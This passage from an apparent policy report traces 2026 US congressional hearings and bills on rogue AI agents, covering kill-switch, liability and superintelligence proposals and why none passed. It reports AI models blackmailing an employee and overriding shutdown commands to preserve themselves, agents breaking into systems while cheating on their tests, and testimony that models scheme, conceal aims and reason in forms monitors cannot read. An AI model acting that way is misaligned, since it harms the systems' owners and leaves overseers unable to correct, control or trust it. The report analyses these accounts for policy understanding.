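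In mid-September Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938. In their letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that recent incidents of "rogue AI agent swarms" breaking into public websites and systems "have removed lingering doubts" about the agents' ability "to wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure". They added that industry-led evaluations were "not enough".

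The senators' phrase "lingering doubts" implies that the evidence available before that summer had not settled what agents are able to do to computer systems. It is not an admission that the blackmail tests had failed to convince anyone, because those tests measured whether a model would act against the people it worked for.

The more relevant earlier evidence was Anthropic's November 2025 report on Chinese hackers who used Claude, but in that case people had chosen the targets and approved the most important steps. By September 2026 the senators could point to agents that had attacked a company without being asked. Their letter suggests that they expected real break-ins to persuade colleagues whom a year of published experiments had not. Because the senators had new evidence to cite, the letter doesn't show that they distrusted the 2025 experiments.

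Campaigners also relied on evidence other than the blackmail tests. On 16 September a coalition that included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI and FAR.AI wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they based their case on "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents and multiple whistleblower accounts". These organisations follow safety research closely, so they almost certainly knew of the blackmail tests and thought this evidence was better.

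### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing two weeks later. The hearing was titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). Altman declined to appear. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

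The Hugging Face breach was the main example. Painter wrote in his testimony that policymakers needed reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). At the hearing, he said the hack was only an offshoot of the agents' more ambitious effort to cheat on their tests. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies might never report many such incidents.

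Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, was the strongest link to the 2025 research. Apollo had advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. Hobbhahn told senators that researchers were already seeing models scheme. He also warned that future agents might conceal their aims "to avoid being caught or shut down", LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, a post published the same day, Hobbhahn (2026) wrote that concerns about scheming were no longer "confined to thought experiments".

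Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "our warning shots", a phrase researchers could have used about the blackmail tests a year earlier. Liu, LaCasse and Roll Call do not report anyone mentioning those tests. Someone may have mentioned them in passing, but they clearly weren't central to the discussion.

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly understand. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, and he knew of no reliable way to monitor this. In its 2025 study, Anthropic had relied on readable reasoning to show that some models cited self-preservation when they chose blackmail, so such experiments may become harder to interpret.

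Competition with China remained the main argument for caution. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China would not pause if America did, and Rick Scott of Florida made a similar point. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place". Gallego was the most sceptical, doubting that a government that tightly restricts the internet and social media would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. This is a good point about Chinese rules at home, but it doesn't settle whether Chinese developers could gain ground while American ones waited for approval.

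Blumenthal urged senators to support S. 2938, but Hawley gave more attention to making AI companies pay for the damage their agents caused, saying "if you break it, you pay for it." The next day, Nextgov's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill making the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking.

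Liability suits the 2026 incidents but not the blackmail tests, because the tests had no victims. The law professor Paul Ohm told the hearing that some criminal statutes may not cover autonomous agents, because prosecutors have to prove that a person intended the crime. For serious harm, he recommended strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless. Its weakness is that it only takes effect once someone has been hurt, although the prospect of paying gives a developer a reason to test more carefully.

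### The new bills

The table lists the main proposals that members introduced or promoted from July onwards.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Developers must be able to slow, suspend or shut down a model |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Comprehensive federal rules for AI |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | A ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new regulator has set rules |
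| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (R) | A shutdown control that companies, not the government, operate |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | Criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Published safety frameworks, disclosure of automated AI research, civil penalties |

Moran is the clearest personal link between the 2025 hearing and the 2026 bills. A year after his exchange with Clark, he joined Ted Lieu of California in sponsoring the AI Kill Switch Act. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 23 July 2026) reported that the act would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

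The timing suggests that the Hugging Face breach prompted the bill, since OpenAI had disclosed the breach two days earlier. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter also attributed the bill to the recent events. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, likewise begins its case for the bill with the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. The 2025 hearing may have made Moran more receptive, but he does not appear to have said so. In September he was still stressing that "we need AI to flourish".

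The bill's central duty also shows little influence from the blackmail tests. Developers would have to maintain the "technical ability to throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a model. In the blackmail test, the company had that ability, and the model tried to blackmail the man who was about to use it. A developer could comply and still depend on a single employee whom the model could intimidate. A bill drafted with the experiment in mind might have required several people to share control over shutting down the model.

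The Sanders-Casar proposal comes closer to the language of S. 2938. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, summarizes the proposal as banning systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands", while S. 2938 covers systems that subvert "oversight or shutdown mechanisms". The resemblance is too slight to show that the proposal borrowed from S. 2938, because researchers had used such phrases for years and the two bills use them differently. S. 2938 would have the government collect data on the behaviour, while the Sanders-Casar bill would outlaw systems capable of it, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Read literally, the ban might cover some of the models that overrode shutdown commands in Palisade Research's 2025 experiments.

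Sanders's concerns changed less than the evidence he gave for them. In 2025 he illustrated the danger of losing control of AI with HAL, a computer in a film. When he and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026, they quoted messages that OpenAI's agents had sent each other, including "Sacrifice rational." He did not cite the laboratory tests in 2025 or when announcing the bill.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were promoting the FRONTIER Act as a broader framework. The coverage does not connect it with the 2025 tests, but news stories are not a reliable source for the definitions in a long bill. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a bipartisan group of six House members had also proposed, soon after the Hugging Face disclosure, to require security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department.

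### Why nothing passed

President Trump opposed the bills from the start. According to Rozen, he said in August that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business". In a social media post on 14 September, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signalled that the House would not act on AI safety before a six-week recess that ran past the November elections. Solender noted that the House had only four days left in session before the elections.

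Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress either. Senators who wanted to act before the elections had to rely on unanimous consent. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill by any other route before the elections "would be impossible". He then sought unanimous consent for his AI Emergency Button Act on 16 September, but the Senate blocked the request, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Two weeks later, a Republican objection also stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). The Senate passed two of Warner's less contentious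 bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency.

The other route was through Cruz's committee. He was negotiating a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but by 29 September they agreed the talks were at a standstill. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026) for *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. He said any markup would now have to wait until the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

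On the same day, Trump and Speaker Johnson met AI executives at the White House. The executives signed a voluntary accord that included "layers of controls and audits", and Trump called it "morally binding". Opponents of legislation could now point to the accord when critics said the government was doing nothing. Kim replied at the next day's hearing that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments. Hawley criticized the companies more harshly, saying they wanted an exemption from antitrust law and to write their own regulations.

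In October, Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, urged the administration to go further by setting federal safety standards and having agencies test models more rigorously, including for attempts to escape a test environment (Johnson 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, CyberScoop).

### After the elections

A backlash against AI featured prominently in the November elections. A House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December was again about hacking by AI agents. Democrats there promised to investigate AI companies and impose new rules on them from January, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, CyberScoop, 2026). Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said companies could not claim their models were "simply too strong or unpredictable to control" while leaving gaps in their own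 security.

Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to make companies test their most powerful models for dangerous hacking abilities before release. This request is narrower than S. 2938, which the group had welcomed in 2025. Testing for hacking ability would not show whether a model resists shutdown or deceives its operators. Plummer also wanted independent evaluators to have enough access to verify companies' safeguards, and these evaluators could examine such behaviour if the terms of their access allowed it.

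Republicans at the hearing preferred to use existing law. Eric Burlison of Missouri, who had asked in September 2025 how people could give an AI values, now wanted to know where current laws fell short before he would consider new ones. He doubted the value of spending two or three years writing a regulation when the technology might look entirely different by then. Johnson pointed to a possible gap in the main federal hacking law, which requires a specific intent to gain unauthorised access. In many of the reported cases, nobody had told the agents to break in.

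Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, argued that the incidents "trace back to human decisions", since people had designed the test environments, issued the passwords and set the goals. David Sacks had similarly blamed the blackmail results on the way researchers built the scenario. Sacks used this argument to discount the results, while Chilson concluded that the law can hold the people who run AI systems responsible when they fail to take reasonable care.

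S. 2938 and the other pending bills lapse in January, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again.
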